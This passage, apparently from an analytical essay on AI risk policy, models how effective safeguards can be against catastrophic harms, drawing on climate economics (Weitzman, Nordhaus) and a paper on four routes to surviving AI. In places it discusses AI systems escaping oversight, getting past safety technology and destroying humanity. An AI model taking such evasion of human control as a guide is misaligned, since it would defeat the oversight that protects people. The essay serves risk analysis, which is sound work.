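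The table would therefore look the same whether severity weakens safeguards or only novelty does. The difference matters for spending because, if novelty is responsible, researchers who describe half of the unforeseen catastrophic risk raise the ceiling on 10 units from zero to 30%, which can save 3 units. If severity is responsible, their work doesn't raise the ceiling. Finding out which is responsible would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar harms of the same severity.

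### Has anyone published such a model?

No published model seems to set a separate ceiling for each severity level, though a few come close in some respects.

*Mitigation Effectiveness*, an unsigned web page from the Delegation Risk Framework, estimates that human review catches 85% of errors, a second AI model 70% and a simple output filter 60%. Together, the three would remove 98.2% of the risk if their failures were independent. The page recommends adding measures for more dangerous uses, but it doesn't lower the figures. It labels many of them low-confidence, so they are weak evidence for any ceiling.

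Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the risk they will tolerate for harms of different severity. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that American operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million. If a reactor only just met the first limit, its remaining barriers would have to contain 99 of every 100 core accidents to meet the second. The regulator therefore demands more effectiveness as the harm gets worse, which is the reverse of the pattern in the model, but the demand doesn't show that a safeguard can meet it.

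*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows where the data for such a model might come from. It estimates the expected harm from people who would misuse AI, with and without its help. Public incident reports and tests on simulated networks were enough to calibrate the estimate for cyberattacks, but the evidence on biological weapons was too limited.

At least one mechanism could make a ceiling fall. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) concerns safeguards on a model that runs on its developer's servers. Its argument mostly assumes that an attacker needs the model's help over days or weeks, which gives the developer time to notice and respond. The argument is hard to make when a handful of requests can do great harm. But the number of requests needed depends on how the attack works, and a severe attack that takes a thousand requests may be easier to stop than a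 mild one that takes two.

### When rare events dominate

In the model, catastrophes account for 60% of the expected loss. For some kinds of loss, which statisticians call heavy-tailed, the rarest events account for nearly all of it. Wealth also has a heavy tail, since a single billionaire can own more than everyone else in town, while adult height has a thin one because nobody is ten times as tall as average.

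Suppose a $1 billion AI accident happens once every ten years, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. The table shows the expected yearly loss from accidents of each size if every tenfold increase in cost makes an accident 5, 20 or 100 times rarer.

| Cost of the accident | 5 times rarer | 20 times rarer | 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
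| $10 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $400 million | $25 million | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | $800 million | $12.5 million | $0.1 million |

If the patterns continued indefinitely, all three columns would have a heavy tail, but rare events would dominate the total only in the first. In that column, a trillion-dollar accident that happens once in 1,250 years accounts for more than half of the expected loss. Accidents above $10 billion make up 80% of the expected loss, but a 30-year record would have an 87% chance of containing none.

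Heavy tails make total effectiveness hard to estimate because the result depends on the largest accident the analyst includes. Suppose the ceiling is 90% for accidents up to $100 billion and 20% for anything larger. In the first column, safeguards can remove at most 53% of the expected loss. With the same safeguards, that figure falls to 36% if the analyst adds a $10 trillion accident to the table, and to 28% with a $100 trillion accident.

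### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails could undermine cost-benefit analysis altogether. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate amplifies an initial warming, and people have observed almost no extreme cases. Averaging over the possible strengths gives the forecast a fat tail, even though it might have a thin tail if the strength were known.

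In the formulas economists commonly use, an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value grows without limit as they get closer to having nothing. If the probability of ruin shrinks more slowly than this value grows, the expected value of having a little more in the worst futures is infinite. People would then have reason to give up nearly everything today as insurance. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

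Weitzman restored a finite answer by limiting the loss to a value placed on civilisation as a whole, similar to the value that governments put on saving a life. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, which is presumably very large and which nobody knows how to measure.

To show that the tail could matter in practice, Weitzman drew on 22 climate studies and assumed a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain, and climate scientists have since narrowed the range. In a reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) put less weight on the formal theorem than on the simple idea behind it, that the importance of the tail depends on how fast probabilities fall compared with how fast damage rises.

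The part about ignorance applies fairly well to AI. A record without failures puts only a loose upper limit on the chance of a rare failure, and AI's record is much shorter than the climate's.

### What if no policy can stop the worst?

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed that tails can matter a great deal but thought the theorem rested on very special assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gave the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Weitzman's formula implies that people should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. Nobody would, because people treat their own destruction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail produces the infinite result only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

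He suggested testing how much the rarest disasters matter by adding rarer and rarer ones to the analysis and seeing whether the best policy stops changing. A city might ban building within 100 metres of a fault line after considering earthquakes that happen once a century. It could then repeat the analysis for earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the best distance hardly changes, the city can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy.

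A regulator choosing between two AI safeguards can apply the same check by adding larger and larger accidents to the table and seeing whether the choice changes. This works even if the total loss never converges.

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem contains no policies. He pointed out that if no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. In the model with three ceilings, a ceiling of zero for catastrophes would leave all 60 units in place whatever the government did, so its decision would depend on the other 40. The choice of policy depends on the expected loss multiplied by the share that a policy can remove.

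This is a good reply to anyone who argues for a particular safeguard just because the stakes are enormous. But unlike an asteroid, an AI system exists only if people decide to build it. If audits and kill switches can do nothing about the worst outcomes, those outcomes are irrelevant to choosing between the two, but more relevant to whether anyone should build the system at all.

Nordhaus also looked for evidence that the climate's tail is fat enough, and found none. Data from the distant past put an upper limit on how sensitive the climate can be, and past economic disasters were not extreme enough to suggest such a tail. AI has no comparably long record, so nobody can rule out a very fat tail for it in the same way.

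### Four routes to survival

A single ceiling of 20% for catastrophes doesn't distinguish between the different ways humanity could escape them. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, separates four. It defines survival as lasting a few thousand years without extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices.

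- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. The obstacle is that money, talent and recent progress all point the other way. Superintelligence may not even be necessary, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, running much of the economy and its weapons, could be dangerous enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. The obstacle is that AI development is a race, and whoever drops out still bears the risk that the others create.
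- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. The obstacle is competition over resources and control. Even AI systems that ignored people and left for space wouldn't solve the problem, because companies would go back to work on systems they could use.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The obstacle, besides human fallibility, is that researchers tend to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones.

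Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail, so the three philosophers multiply the chances of failure. Each chance assumes that the earlier routes have already failed:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

They compare it to tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head is enough to survive. The table gives their examples.

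| View | Chance of success (technical plateau, ban, alignment, oversight) | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Fan of a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ ninefold on the chance that each of the four routes to survival fails, which compounds to a factor of 6,561 in the chance of destruction. The paper mistakenly applies that factor to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold. The paper also gives the wrong range for someone who thinks each route has a 5% to 25% chance of succeeding. That person's chance of destruction should be between 32% and 81%, not between 24% and 81%.

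Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who thinks a plateau of either kind is 80% likely still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, that person must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success. The arithmetic is right, but giving each of the four routes a 53% chance is enough to bring the risk below 5%, and giving each 70% brings it down to 0.8%. So the multiplication alone doesn't show that the risk is significant. That depends on whether the obstacles to each route are serious enough to rule out figures like 70%.

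### When the routes fail together

The formula handles dependence as long as each chance assumes that the earlier routes have failed. The usual mistake is to estimate each route's chance on its own, say at 50%, and then multiply.

| How the routes are linked | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 6.25% |
| A ban becomes 70% likely once the technical plateau fails | 3.75% |
| Oversight becomes only 20% likely once alignment fails | 10% |
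| All four always fail together | 50% |

Cappelen and colleagues call the obstacles to the four routes structurally independent, but later accept that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. An AI system in conflict with humanity is harder to control, so oversight is least reliable when people most need it. A link between routes can also help, as the second row of the table shows. If AI progress does not plateau and frightening accidents follow, they might make a ban more likely.

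Work on one route can also weaken another. In the philosophers' Crucial Scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody stops AI development. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose better safety technology raises the chance of oversight from 50% to 60%, but fewer accidents lower the chance of a ban from 50% to 35%. The formula then gives a 6.5% risk of destruction, up from 6.25%.

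Even so, preventing a particular accident certainly spares its victims and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. Accidents don't reliably lead to bans. The philosophers note that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor polluting devices in general.

### Four policies and their ceilings

Disagreements about AI policy are often disagreements about which ceilings are low.

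| Policy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Halt development | Once dangerous systems exist, every safeguard against catastrophe has a very low ceiling |
| Build many layers | Each layer may have a low ceiling, but the layers fail for different reasons |
| Build resilience | Preventing surprises has a low ceiling, and limiting their damage has a higher one |
| Govern present harms first | Known harms have high ceilings, and today's safeguards are far below them |

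People who want to halt AI development, such as the researchers at MIRI, can argue that other policies barely reduce the largest harm in the model, which comes from catastrophe. If each safeguard removes only 2% of the catastrophic risk, ten of them remove only about 18%, even if they fail independently. Recovery plans are useless after extinction, and perfect control of minor harms prevents only 1 unit of harm in every 100.

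A halt also has a ceiling. If a ban has a 40% chance of holding and would then prevent 90% of the catastrophic loss, it removes 36% of that loss on average, or about 22 units. That is more than the 12 units the model assigns to other safeguards, but the model leaves out the benefits of AI that people would give up under a ban. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their examples of people abandoning a technology after an accident, such as the end of airships after the *Hindenburg* disaster, has lasted anywhere near a thousand years.

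Supporters of layers reply that developers can add a layer immediately, without waiting for international agreement, and that it will remain in place if a ban collapses. AI companies mostly take this view. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as combining complementary measures and then testing whether they reduce the risk as intended. Five layers that each remove only 20% of a risk together remove 67% of it if they fail independently, but only 20% if they always fail together.

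The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting who can have powerful AI. They argue that restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure. Resilience also helps against harms that nobody foresaw. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared for an outage, whether it is caused by a criminal, a rogue AI system or a flood.

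In the model, resilience that cut the damage from every harm by a fifth would prevent 12 of the 61 units of damage that remain after the other safeguards. But *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* finds that resilience measures tend to be specific to one risk. Fixing flaws in a power grid's software, for example, does nothing against a biological virus. In the version of the model where only novelty matters, unforeseen harms cause 26 of the 61 units. If resilience doesn't reduce those, it prevents only 7 units.

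Resilience may still do more against extinction than its critics allow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument that AI will kill everyone has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. But the paper also cautions that humanity could lose its influence gradually, through dependence on AI, with no disaster to recover from. It adds that the institutions meant to prevent a catastrophe may be the ones people would need to recover from it, so prevention and recovery could fail together.

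People who want to govern present harms first can reply that theirs are the only gains anyone can check. A city, for example, can count complaints about a hiring tool before and after it starts enforcing the law. Regulators also gain experience from such cases, and known harms may build up into extreme ones. Cappelen and colleagues lend this view some support, but only if AI reaches a strong technical plateau. In that case, they say, safety research should concentrate on less dramatic risks such as misinformation. But nobody will know whether there is a plateau until much of the time to prepare has gone.

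A government can pursue several of these policies at once, but they compete for money and can also interfere with each other. Defenders already use AI to find and fix flaws in software, and a halt that froze AI at its present level would leave both defenders and attackers with today's tools. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which side would gain more from the next generation of models.
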